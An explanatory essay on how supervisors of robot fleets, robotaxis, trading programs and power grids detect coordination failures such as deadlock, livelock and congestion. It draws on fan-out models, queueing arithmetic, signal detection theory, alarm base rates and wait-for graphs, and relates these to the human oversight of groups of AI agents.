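# How Supervisors of Automated Robot Fleets Detect Coordination Failures, and What This Teaches about Overseeing AI Agents

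## Fleet supervision and the failures that arise between machines

A fleet is a group of machines or programs that work in a shared environment under common management, such as the robots in a warehouse, a company's driverless taxis, a trading firm's programs, or the automatic controls on an electricity grid. Its supervisor is a person who watches the whole fleet and intervenes when something goes wrong, without steering each machine. Some of the failures a supervisor has to catch arise between machines rather than within any single one. Engineers and psychologists have studied this kind of supervision for decades. It now matters for AI agents too (AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools), because people increasingly run them in groups.

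Two robots meet head-on in a warehouse aisle wide enough for only one. Each follows a rule to stop when something blocks its path and wait until the path is clear, so each waits for the other to move. Each robot's motors, battery and sensors pass every self-check, and its status correctly reads "waiting for clear path". A robot sends a fault message when it finds that a condition it checks has been violated, and neither finds a violation here because stopping was the right thing for each to do. The failure is that the robots are blocking each other, and neither one checks for that.

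A warehouse robot also stops to give way many times in a normal shift, and for the first half minute a permanent standstill looks exactly like one of these stops. *Distributed motion coordination for multi-robot systems under LTL specifications* (2021) defines a deadlocked robot as one that stays stopped forever. Nobody can observe that, so the paper suggests fixing in advance the longest time a robot may stay stopped and treating any longer stop as a possible deadlock. Setting this limit is a judgement, because a short limit flags a lot of normal waiting while a long one leaves the aisle blocked.

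### One machine, many machines, and what lies between them

An emergent coordination failure arises from how machines affect one another and can occur while each machine works as designed. Safety engineers make much the same distinction. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* presents a hazard analysis method that covers accidents caused by unsafe interactions among components, even when no component has failed. The *STPA Primer* calls these component interaction accidents, as opposed to component failure accidents.

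Mogul, in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, used "emergent" for behaviour that people cannot easily predict from a system's components. Rushby, in *Emergent Misbehavior*, asked whether such failures are emergent or just unexpected, and leaned towards "unexpected", but allowed that treating them as different in kind may still help. Anyone who wrote the two robots' rules side by side would quickly predict the standstill in the aisle. The distinction matters little to a supervisor, who needs to know where in the system the failure lies because that determines which instruments can detect it.

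A rough test for a coordination failure is to imagine each machine running alone and ask whether it would still fail. A robot with a burnt-out wheel motor would stop even on an empty floor, so the fault is in that one machine, and the robot can usually report it. If an overnight update gives forty robots a map with a wall that does not exist, all forty may halt in front of it in the morning, but each would have halted there alone too. This is a common-cause failure, in which many machines fail at once because they share a component, a rule or a surrounding condition. The two robots in the aisle had a coordination failure, because each would have driven straight through if the other had been elsewhere.

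The test does not settle every case. Suppose low afternoon sun comes through the loading doors and dazzles the robots' cameras, and every robot near the doors slows to a crawl, as designed. The queue behind them backs up across a junction and stops traffic in the rest of the building. This looks like a common-cause failure because a shared condition set it off. But no robot failed, and a robot alone would only have been late. The case belongs under both headings. The distinction is still useful because blinds on the doors would block the sun but would not prevent another slowdown from blocking the junction.

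Coordination failures come in a few recurring forms. A deadlock is a standstill in which each machine in a circle waits for the next to move. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), a thesis on warehouse transport, takes over four conditions from the computer scientist Edward Coffman and colleagues, all of which must hold for a deadlock to occur. In the aisle they look like this:

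- Only one robot fits on a stretch of floor (mutual exclusion).
- Each robot keeps its own stretch while it waits for the next (hold and wait).
- Nobody can take a stretch away from the robot standing on it (no preemption).
- The first robot waits for the second one's stretch and the second for the first one's (circular wait).

A deadlock needs all four conditions, so removing any one dissolves it. A supervisor who orders one robot to back up removes the third condition.

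In a livelock, machines keep reacting to one another but make no progress. In the thesis's example, two storage machines need the same shelf, and each repeatedly retreats to let the other in. Oscillation is a pattern of movement or decisions that repeatedly returns the system to an earlier state, as when fixing one deadlock creates another, and fixing that one restores the first. The thesis counts oscillation that blocks progress as a form of livelock, but livelock can also occur without oscillation, when machines keep dodging one another without repeating a position. Congestion is milder, because machines competing for the same space or capacity slow one another down but work still gets through. In a cascade, each failure makes the next more likely, as when an overloaded power line switches off and its load shifts onto neighbouring lines.

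These forms leave different traces. In a deadlock, the robots stop moving. In a livelock they keep moving, so measures of activity look normal and the supervisor has to check whether tasks are being finished. A cascade may leave very little time to check anything. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) discusses the sociologist Charles Perrow's explanation for this. Perrow singled out systems with both "interactive complexity", where parts interact in unplanned ways that people cannot see or cannot immediately understand, and "tight coupling", where a change in one part quickly affects the others. In such systems, a small event can escalate before the operators understand it, and Perrow concluded that accidents are inevitable. Dulac and colleagues think this is too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy Perrow considered was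 redundancy. Designers can also loosen the coupling. In their account, air traffic control divides the sky into sectors with tightly limited handovers and keeps aircraft far enough apart that controllers can correct a mistake before it endangers anyone. Extra spacing between warehouse robots would also give a supervisor more time to respond, but it would reduce throughput somewhat.

### Supervisory control, and four people who do it

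The engineer Thomas Sheridan calls the supervisor's side of this "supervisory control". The term comes from an analogy with managing staff, in which a supervisor gives general directions and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and send back summaries. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop of nine experts, gives a strict definition and a broad one. In the strict sense, people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it now and then and receive information from it, while the computer senses the environment and acts on it in a continuous loop. The broad sense also covers a computer that only condenses data for display, or that turns a person's commands into detailed actions without immediate feedback.

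The supervisor works in a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening where necessary, and learning from the result. Monitoring and small adjustments repeat at short intervals, while lessons feed back into plans slowly. Sheridan and Hennessy note that one supervisor may serve many low-level control systems and so cannot be aware of everything happening in them. They add that the layers of such a system hide one another's activity. This is efficient in normal conditions but makes the state of the whole system very hard to assess in abnormal ones.

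How much of a fleet a supervisor sees varies greatly by job. A warehouse floor controller typically has a live map showing each robot's position, task, battery and status, and a count of completed orders. The controller can pause a zone, reassign a task, reroute a robot, or send a colleague to move one by hand.

A robotaxi remote assistant sees one car at a time. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the assistant has live feeds from the car's exterior cameras, which can be rewound, and a three-dimensional picture of what the car perceives. The assistant can answer the car's request for help, mark a lane as closed or propose a path, and the car's software decides whether to follow the advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles and that they do not continuously monitor any vehicle or set of vehicles. Waymo's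 letter to the US senator Edward Markey says that an exchange typically lasts seconds, after which the assistant returns to a pool and takes a request from another vehicle. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that its specialists also respond when a truck requests help, and that if nobody responds the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

Waymo's figures come to roughly 43 vehicles per assistant, but no assistant watches 43 vehicles, so the ratio is not a fan-out (the number of machines one person can supervise at an acceptable level of performance). If five cars blocked one another at a junction, five assistants could each receive a sensible question about one car. Detecting the jam would depend on other staff and software. The most senior and experienced of the 70 or so assistants form an Event Response Team, which responds to collisions and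 other incidents in the field.

Staff on a trading risk desk see their own firm's positions, profits and losses, and the rate at which its programs send orders, usually against preset limits. They can lower a limit, cancel open orders or switch a program off. They see other firms' programs only through prices and volumes, so they miss part of many interactions. Operators in a grid control room see power flows, voltages, frequency and the state of switches across their own territory, often with software that estimates what would happen if a given line went out of service. They can change how much power stations produce, switch lines in or out and, as a last resort, cut customers off.

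*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of an AI system as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor the system and intervene when the risks require it. The floor controller, the risk desk and the grid operator all monitor and intervene. The remote assistant intervenes without monitoring, because the cars' software determines when a human should look.

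### Five steps of detection

For a supervisor to catch a failure in time, five things have to happen.

1. A sign of trouble exists.
2. An instrument or a program records it.
3. A display or an alarm shows it.
4. A person notices it and understands what it means.
5. That person passes it to someone who can act, or acts on it directly.

In the aisle, the sign of failure is two robots stopped nose to nose with unfinished tasks. The fleet software logs both positions every second, so the sign is recorded. But the controller's map marks each robot with the same green "waiting" icon as thirty others, and nothing on the screen shows which robot is waiting for which. Detection has failed at the third step, and closer attention from the controller would do little to help because the map leaves out the relevant fact.

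The fourth step has several parts. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) uses the psychologist Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. A controller may perceive two stationary robots without realising that they are waiting for each other. Another may realise this but not foresee that the packing station at the end of the aisle will run out of goods in ten minutes. For the fifth step, Gaube and colleagues point out that anyone who intervenes must understand that action is needed and have the control to carry it out. In a large organisation, the person who understands the problem is often not the one who can act on it, and the handover between them adds delay.

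### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic explanation of why people so often fail at the fourth step. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), her short paper on process plants and flight decks, starts with designers who consider the human operator unreliable and try to eliminate the role. They automate everything they know how to automate, which leaves the operator with the rare, hard cases and the job of watching the automatic system.

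Taking over in a hard case requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator who has only monitored for a long time may now be an inexperienced one, who overcorrects and makes the process swing around its target. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, since people build it up by using it and seeing the results. The operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who must take over in an emergency doesn't have that time, and needs more skill than on a normal day because something is already wrong.

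Watching is also unreliable. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happened for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write numbers down without noticing what they are. The fourth step then fails even though the record and the display are correct. Automation can also hide the sign itself, because a controller that keeps compensating for a drift conceals the trend until nobody can stop it. Similarly, fleet software that reroutes robots around a blocked aisle keeps orders flowing while the neighbouring aisles fill up.

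Bainbridge was writing about operators of a single plant or aircraft, and the argument needs some adjustment for fleets. Many fleet supervisors are busy all day, and Bainbridge grants that operators who handle frequent alarms get plenty of practice. A remote assistant who answers cars' questions for a whole shift stays good at solving problems with one car. Resolving jams between cars takes a different skill, and these jams have a much lower base rate (how often the condition occurs at all, before anyone considers an alarm), so the argument applies most strongly to failures that arise between machines. Frequent alarms also have a drawback, because when many of them need no action they lead to alarm fatigue, a slower or weaker response to the next one. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the largest investment in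 training that person.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers can use a mathematical model to calculate what follows from stated assumptions, such as how many robots one person can attend to if each needs help every ten minutes. The calculation can show that a staffing plan is impossible, but not that real supervisors behave as assumed.

Experimenters can show the same failure to many people and time each response. Sheridan and Hennessy warn that people may behave differently when a simulator produces a rare event on schedule, because the event is then no longer rare. They also object to using students in place of skilled operators in studies of decision making. One workshop member, the Delft engineer Henk Stassen, estimated that people typically need at least 100 to 400 hours of experience before they control a complex system as a practised operator would.

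Researchers can observe things in the field that they would miss in a laboratory, such as habitual shortcuts, company policy and the way a team divides its work. But plants differ, and observers must wait for a deadlock to happen.

Incident reports describe real failures with real stakes, but usually in too little detail. Sheridan and Hennessy found that standard reports do not routinely contain the data needed to reconstruct how people and machines performed together. In one study of nuclear plant failures, researchers had only four major events to work with and spent nearly 120 hours on each to recover the operators' decisions. Bainbridge adds that people may report some types of error more readily than others and may disagree about where an error came from.

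Reports also leave out the failures that somebody caught. If a floor controller clears nine standstills within a minute each and the tenth stops the whole building, only the tenth gets a report, and anyone reading the reports would conclude that controllers never notice standstills. This is one reason Sheridan and Hennessy wanted supervisory systems to record operators' recoveries along with their errors. They wrote that operators "should get credit for the recoveries".

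## What mathematical models say about a supervisor's attention and alarms

Before buying any machines, an engineer planning a fleet can use simple arithmetic to estimate how many of them one supervisor can look after and how many of the alarms will point to a real problem. In their simplest form, both estimates depend on the machines, or the checks on them, being independent of one another, and coordination failures violate that condition.

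### Deriving fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from a very simple robot. It drives in whatever compass direction its user chooses and stops when it meets a tree or a rock. The longer the user ignores it, the less progress it is likely to be making. Neglect time is how long the robot can go unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long the user then needs to get it working well again. One robot therefore takes up a fraction of the user's time equal to interaction time divided by the sum of the two, and fan-out is the inverse of that fraction:

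fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, reach the same result by counting. If each robot runs well alone for three minutes (its neglect time) and then needs one minute of attention, the user can attend to three other robots during those three minutes, which makes four in all. For a mixed fleet, they check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the user to attend to all the others, so a single robot that needs constant attention can make the whole team unmanageable.

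A higher fan-out doesn't always mean more work gets done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so its neglect time goes up even though it covers less ground.

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the idea with 18 simulated robots searching a maze for ten targets. Eight people competed for prize money. Neglect time had been hard to measure because users stepped in before a robot got stuck and often didn't trust it to solve small problems, so they used activity time, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. They measured fan-out as the average number of robots working at once. It was 1.5 for robots that stopped at obstacles, 2.9 for robots that bounced off them and 5.1 for robots that planned a way round. In a maze with fewer obstacles, fan-out for the planning robots reached 9.1.

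Nobody can observe interaction time directly, because most of it is thinking. Olsen and Wood calculated it by dividing activity time by fan-out, and expected it to be the same for all three robot types because the controls were the same. In the first test, any differences were small enough to be due to chance. But when they varied the speed of the bouncing robots, interaction time rose from about 2.5 to 3.5 as fan-out rose from 1.6 to 4.4. Their explanation is that with more robots running, the user spends longer choosing which one to help and recalling what it was doing. If so, interaction time measured on a single robot will be too short for a fleet, and the fan-out calculated from it will be too high.

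### Adding the time machines spend waiting

The basic formula also leaves out the time a machine spends waiting for its supervisor. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add it to the denominator:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

In the example above, an average wait of two minutes would cut the fan-out from four to two. A machine may wait in a queue while the supervisor is busy with another one, or it may wait because the supervisor has not realised that it needs help.

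Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of wait with 12 people, each supervising four simulated drones on a bombing mission. On average, drones waited 35 seconds in the queue and 264 seconds for someone to notice them. Including these waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how the software supported the operator. The reduction was 36% when the software armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Another version highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes. People using it became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed attention.

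Only three people used each version, so the comparison between versions is weak. The researchers also counted a drone as unnoticed whenever it needed help and the operator was doing nothing, though the operator may sometimes have been thinking silently. Even so, the large gap between 35 and 264 seconds suggests that handling each request faster would have recovered only a small part of the lost time, because most of the delay arose at the fourth step of detection, where a person has to notice the sign and understand it.

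*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers still use fan-out to estimate how many drones one person can control. In the paper's trial of a mixed-reality display, six professional pilots kept track of the situation with five to ten drones. With more, they shifted towards reacting to exceptions.

### Why the machines have to be independent

Crandall and colleagues state in a footnote that their formula applies only if the robots are independent, meaning that no robot can do another's job and that one robot's performance does not depend on another's.

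The derivation depends on this because it treats neglect time as a fixed property of the robot. A warehouse robot might run unattended for an hour on an empty floor, but for only ten minutes when fifty others use the same aisles. Each added robot then shortens the neglect time of the others, so a measurement on one robot no longer shows how many a person can handle. The formula also counts one interaction per robot, but to clear a jam, a supervisor has to look at several robots together, and backing one up may free ten others or block another aisle.

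The researchers knew that robots can interfere with one another and deliberately left this out. Olsen and Goodrich mention that robots starting in the same corner run into one another, and treat this as a limit of the task that interferes with studying the interface. Olsen and Wood saw such crowding in their early tests and spread the robots around the edge of the maze to get rid of it. Crandall and Cummings (2007) likewise assume independent tasks. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, simulate 100 robots that learn from human help, each in its own copy of the environment. In their model, the probability of the fleet's next state is the product of the separate probabilities for each robot, so no robot can get in another's way. These simplifications are sensible for comparing interfaces or learning methods. But for a fleet whose machines share aisles or roads, the resulting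 fan-out estimates how well one person can handle individual faults and leaves out jams.

### A queue of requests

Requests for help can overlap even when the machines operate independently. Suppose one remote assistant serves 40 vehicles, and each vehicle requests help at random about once an hour and needs one minute of help on average. With a neglect time of 60 minutes and an interaction time of one minute, the basic formula gives a fan-out of 61, which suggests that one assistant could easily handle 40 vehicles.

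Forty requests an hour keep the assistant busy for 40 minutes in every 60, or 67% of the time. If most requests are short and a few are long, the standard result from queueing theory (the mathematics of waiting lines) is:

average wait = busy share / (1 − busy share) × average time per request

The busy share here is two thirds, so the average wait is two minutes. The formula slightly overstates the load for a fleet this small, because a vehicle already waiting cannot send another request. Correcting for this gives a busy share of 64% and an average wait of a minute and a half.

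With 61 vehicles, the maximum fan-out allows, the assistant would be busy 91% of the time and each vehicle would wait nearly six minutes for a minute of help. Fan-out doesn't account for this because it assumes that requests come one after another, with no gaps or overlaps. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. At that limit, this assistant could handle about 42 vehicles.

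When ten assistants share a queue and together serve 400 vehicles, each is still busy 67% of the time, but the average wait falls from two minutes to about three seconds because at least one of the ten is usually free.

Now suppose the traffic lights fail across a district, and each vehicle asks for help every 20 minutes. The 40 vehicles send two requests a minute, but the single assistant can answer only one. About 9 vehicles are stuck after ten minutes and about 13 after twenty. The number grows until roughly half the fleet is stuck, and it stops there only because stuck vehicles send no new requests. By then a vehicle waits about 20 minutes for help. Once the lights are back, the assistant needs more than half an hour to clear the backlog.

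Ten assistants sharing 400 vehicles would do no better. They would receive twenty requests a minute, answer ten, and end up with about 200 vehicles stuck. A shared queue helps when several vehicles happen to need help at once, but not when all of them need it for the same reason. Waymo's robotaxis ran into this kind of backlog during a power cut in San Francisco.

In this example the vehicles get stuck for the same reason but do not block one another. If each stuck vehicle also blocked the road for others, the common-cause failure would become a cascade, in which requests would multiply as the queue grew and far more than half the fleet could end up stationary.

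Operators can choose which robot to help first. *Route Planning and Operator Allocation in Robot Fleets* (Dahiya, 2023) gives each robot a priority index based on its own condition, and in simulations this came close to the best possible allocation. But a better order does not increase the number of requests an operator can answer. Because the index depends only on each robot's own condition, it also gives no extra weight to the robot at the front of a jam, although helping that robot might release six behind it.

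The queue also helps with detection. An assistant who sees one car at a time could miss the surge, but a person or program watching the rate of requests would see it triple within minutes.

### Hits, misses and thresholds

A supervisor who cannot watch every machine has to rely on alarms, and signal detection theory describes how those alarms can be wrong. At each check, the detector either raises an alarm or stays silent. An alarm is a hit if the condition being monitored is present and a false alarm if it is absent. Silence is a miss if the condition is present and a correct rejection if it is absent.

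How often each outcome occurs depends on the detector's sensitivity, which is how well its readings separate the two cases, and its threshold, which is how high a reading must be to set off the alarm. One such threshold is how long a robot can be stopped before the alarm goes off. Raising a threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed problems, and lowering it has the opposite effect. Reducing both kinds of error requires better information, such as which robot each stopped robot is waiting for.

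*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, by Wickens and Colcombe, illustrates the trade-off between misses and false alarms with an alert that warned student pilots about simulated aircraft that would come too close. At the higher threshold, the alert caught 36 of 46 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms for 34 harmless aircraft. At the lower threshold, it caught 42 conflicts and gave 16 false alarms. Lowering the threshold thus prevented six misses but added six false alarms, while the standard measure of sensitivity, d′ (the distance between the average readings with and without a conflict, in units of their spread), stayed at roughly 1.3 to 1.4. Wickens and Colcombe note that designers typically set thresholds low because they assume that a miss is worse than a false alarm.

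### Why most alarms for rare events are false

More than half of the aircraft in that experiment were on conflicting paths, so at the lower threshold 42 of the 58 alarms were right. If only one aircraft in 1,000 were on a conflicting path, a detector equally good at telling dangerous aircraft from harmless ones would be right about once in 500 alarms. Harmless aircraft would be so much more common that they would cause almost all the alarms.

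A much better detector has the same problem if the condition is rare enough. Suppose one catches 99% of deadlocks and raises a false alarm in only 1% of the checks where there is none, and suppose a deadlock is present in 1 check out of 10,000. A million checks would then give, on average:

| | Deadlock present | No deadlock | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Silence | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
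| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are real. A supervisor who knows only that the detector is "99% accurate" might expect about 99% of them to be real. Silence is very reliable in this example, because the detector is wrong only about once in every million times it stays silent.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argue in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that car collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of warnings will precede a real collision, even if the system has a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) describe the same effect in very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*.

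In general, if b is the base rate, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate per check, the chance that an alarm is real is:

h × b / (h × b + f × (1 − b))

For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate has to be about as low as the base rate, which in this example means 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100. A designer could lower it that far by raising the alarm threshold, but the detector would then miss more deadlocks. If its readings follow bell curves of equal width with and without a deadlock, it would catch about 82% of deadlocks instead of 99%.

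Another approach is to require two alarms in a row. If errors on successive checks were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall from 1% to 0.01%, and the hit rate would still be 98%. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. If a long but harmless queue at a packing station looks like a deadlock on the first check, it probably still looks like one ten seconds later. The second check helps only if it uses different information or comes after the queue has had time to move.

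### The number of pairs

These calculations get harder when the detector has to look at relations between machines, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the fleet's size. A fleet of n machines has n × (n − 1) / 2 pairs, so 100 machines form 4,950 pairs and 1,000 machines form 499,500.

Suppose software checks each of 100 robots once a minute with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It raises about 60 false alarms an hour, which is a lot for one person. Checking every pair of robots, with the same frequency and false-alarm rate, raises nearly 3,000 an hour. Reducing that to one an hour would require a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 300,000. Checking pairs can also miss failures, since a deadlock can involve three robots waiting on one another in a circle, and 100 robots form 161,700 groups of three.

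Most of these checks are unnecessary in a warehouse, because robots at opposite ends of the building cannot block each other's path. If each robot has at most four neighbours close enough to matter, 100 robots have no more than 200 relevant pairs, and that number grows in proportion to the fleet's size. Skipping the other checks requires knowing in advance which machines can affect one another. Distance is a good guide for collisions and blocked aisles, but two robots far apart can still compete for the same lift or packing station. Distance doesn't help with trading programs, which affect one another through prices.

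### What the calculations leave out

The queueing and fan-out figures above all treat the supervisor as a server with a fixed average speed. A practised controller may need only ten seconds to clear a jam that takes a beginner five minutes, and may also anticipate it. An average based on routine requests will also underestimate how long the rarest problems take, because of the fading skill that Bainbridge described.

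Supervisors also have information that the detector lacks. A floor controller who knows that a delivery has just arrived will expect a queue near the loading doors and can dismiss an alarm there at a glance. The same alarm at three in the morning deserves a closer look. In the formula, the base rate varies by place and hour, and an experienced supervisor adjusts for this without calculating.

Standard signal detection theory also requires each event to be clearly either a signal or not. In *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) argue that what counts as a signal often varies with context and over time, and their version lets an event be a signal to some degree. This suits congestion, because there is no exact moment when heavy traffic becomes a jam. The standard theory does not distinguish useful alarms from nuisance alarms either. If the fleet software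 correctly reports a deadlock that it is about to resolve itself, the alarm counts as a hit even though the supervisor has nothing to do.

Fleet alarms also tend to arrive in related groups. One robot that stops in a main aisle may set off thirty alarms from the robots behind it. The base-rate calculation counts these as thirty separate pieces of evidence, but they have one cause and need one action. If the software displays them as one group, they give the supervisor stronger evidence of a jam than any single alarm could. Listing them separately creates an alarm flood, in which the supervisor may miss an unrelated alarm.

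How well people cope with alarms depends on more than the share that are real. In an experiment that Stanton describes in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, participants had to pick out target alarms that made up 2%, 6% or 10% of the total. How well they did depended on how fast the alarms arrived, but not on the share that were targets. Supervisors also change their behaviour after many false alarms, and people who approve AI agents' actions may tire in a similar way. A model that assumes a person always catches the same share of real problems is therefore at best a starting point.

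## How software detects deadlocks and broken teamwork

The calculations above assume that a detector makes mistakes at a fixed rate. Fleet software can often detect deadlocks much more reliably than that, because it already records which stretch of floor each robot occupies and which stretch it needs next. Together, these records show which robot is waiting for which. The controller's map of the blocked aisle did not show this.

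### Wait-for graphs

In a wait-for graph, each machine is a point, and an arrow runs from each waiting machine to the one it waits for. If each machine waits for only one other and keeps to its route, a loop of arrows means a deadlock.

Suppose four robots reach a crossing at the same moment. The crossing has four squares, each with room for one robot. The robots keep to the right, and each has driven onto its first square.

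| Robot | Heading | Occupies | Needs next | Waits for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | north | south-east square | north-east square | B |
| B | west | north-east square | north-west square | C |
| C | south | north-west square | south-west square | D |
| D | east | south-west square | south-east square | A |

The arrows lead from A to B, C, D and back to A, so none of the four can move. If D were turning right instead of going straight, it would leave the crossing without needing A's square, and C, B and A could follow in turn. On a live map, both situations start out as a cluster of robots at a crossing, but only the deadlock forms a loop in the graph. The software can therefore raise an alarm at once instead of waiting for a time limit.

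Following arrows also avoids checking every possible group of robots. If each of 100 robots waits for at most one other, the graph has at most 100 arrows, and a program that follows them finds loops of any length.

A fifth robot, E, that stops behind A is not part of the loop but cannot move until someone breaks it. *A traffic management system for large and heterogeneous vehicles* (2026) describes a detector for guided vehicles on narrow industrial sites. The detector builds a graph of which vehicle gives way to which and searches it for loops. It also handles vehicles that are giving way to one already in a deadlock. A floor controller needs to know which robots are in the loop and which are stuck behind it, because reversing E does not free the others. A cannot reverse because E is in the way, but reversing B, C or D by one square lets the others through.

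Some loops are harmless. A robot waiting for either of two lifts has an arrow to the robot in each, but it needs only one lift to come free, so a loop through one lift does not matter as long as the robot in the other can still leave. When robots have such alternatives, the program has to look for a group of waiting machines whose arrows all lead to other members of the group. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* describes a more detailed diagram for these cases, the resource allocation graph, which has separate points for the users and the resources they request.

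A floor can also stop without a loop when vehicles must pass in a set order. *OpenRing* (2026) covers one-way lanes divided into segments that each hold several vehicles, and draws an arrow from one full segment to another when the front vehicle in the first needs to enter the second. With fixed routes and vehicles moving one at a time, every deadlock contains a loop of full segments. But if a plan also requires vehicle 7 to cross before vehicle 8, and vehicle 7 is stuck elsewhere, vehicle 8 waits in front of an empty segment, and a graph that records only occupied space has no arrow for that wait.

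The company that runs the fleet software can read the arrows from its own records, but an outside observer has to infer them. *STCLocker* (2025), a method for testing driverless cars, uses only the cars' movements and states. It draws an arrow when a car has stopped and that car's estimated intentions suggest that another car is the reason. Warehouses with vehicles from several manufacturers have a similar problem. Rathi (2023) explains in *A novel deadlock control algorithm for a heterogeneous fleet* that vehicles under separate management systems treat one another as moving obstacles, and two on the same path can deadlock with neither able to resolve it. Each system has only its own half of the loop, which is one reason Rathi connects all the vehicles to a single traffic manager through a common communication standard.

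### Measuring progress over time

A livelock may never produce a loop. When two storage machines keep retreating to let each other in, the arrows between them appear and vanish, and each snapshot can look like one machine giving way as normal. The software has to compare snapshots over time, much as grid operators do to detect power swinging back and forth between regions.

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) use several such measures in *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation*, a simulation study by MIT and the warehouse automation company Symbotic. They count a robot as stalled if its next five planned actions are all waits. They also track each robot's remaining distance to its goals and the number of tasks the fleet completes between planning rounds. A robot driving in circles never counts as stalled, but its remaining distance stops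 shrinking.

A robot's remaining distance to its goal can also be misleading. In one run with 100 simulated robots, a jam built up while the software assigned priorities at random. The researchers then switched to a better method, and the number of completed tasks began to recover about 15 rounds of planning later. During the recovery, robots at the edge of the jam drove away from their goals to let others out. An alarm based on each robot's progress would have flagged the robots that were clearing the jam, so a supervisor also needs to see the fleet's total output.

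Congestion is harder to define because everyone still makes some progress. *DeepFleet* (2025), Amazon's paper on models that predict robot traffic, measures it as the share of travel time that robots lose to one another:

congestion delay = (actual travel time − travel time without interference) / actual travel time

The travel time without interference is how long the trip would take if robots could pass through one another. A trip that takes 100 seconds but would take 80 without interference has a congestion delay of 20%.

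Total output can reveal congestion that no single robot's status shows. In the Symbotic-style layout, 100 robots completed about 1,540 tasks but 120 completed only about 1,360, according to Zheng and colleagues' figures. In *Analysing the Effects of Congestion on Hybrid Order Picking Systems*, Street, Jujjavarapu and colleagues simulated vehicles that share aisles with human pickers. Ten vehicles raised throughput by 105% when crowding in the aisles did not slow them down, but by only 3% when it slowed them a lot. Under the strongest slowdown, adding any vehicles reduced throughput.

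The simplest way to monitor progress is to time how long a robot has been on one stretch of floor and raise an alarm at a fixed limit. But Street and colleagues note that travel times become less predictable as an area fills up, so any single limit works poorly. Suppose crossing an empty aisle takes an average of 20 seconds, with a standard deviation of 5, and crossing a busy one takes an average of 60, with a standard deviation of 30. If the times follow bell curves, a limit of 40 seconds gives almost no false alarms in the empty aisle, but about three quarters of ordinary crossings in the busy aisle set it off. A limit of 120 seconds reduces that to about 2%, but a robot stuck in the empty aisle then goes unreported for two minutes. If another robot arrives every 15 seconds, eight more are waiting behind it by then.

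A short limit causes another problem if the software responds automatically. Two robots that meet head-on and stop at the same time also reach the limit at the same time, back up together and meet again, which turns the deadlock into a livelock. Giving each robot a different, random waiting time usually breaks the pattern.

The software could instead compare each trip with the usual time for that level of traffic. But traffic rises as a jam builds, and the allowed time rises with it, so the alarm might never sound during the jam.

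### When a team stops working as a team

Machines in a team can also stop coordinating while they are all still moving. Kaminka and Tambe (2000), in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, studied this failure in software pilots for a battlefield simulation and in simulated football teams.

In one run, three helicopters, two attackers and a scout, flew towards a way-point. The attackers were to land there while the scout flew ahead to find the enemy. A sensor failure kept one attacker from detecting the way-point, so it flew on with the scout while the other landed. In another run, the scout found the enemy and radioed the attackers to join it, but one never received the message and stayed behind indefinitely.

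Kaminka and Tambe collected dozens of similar reports, and the agents involved did not detect the failure in any of them. Each agent carried on as if the others were coordinating with it, because it had received no message to the contrary. Human observers usually noticed quickly, even without knowing the cause. Seeing one attacker on the ground and the other flying away was enough to tell them something was wrong. The researchers preliminarily estimated that more than 30% of the reported failures broke a relation between agents.

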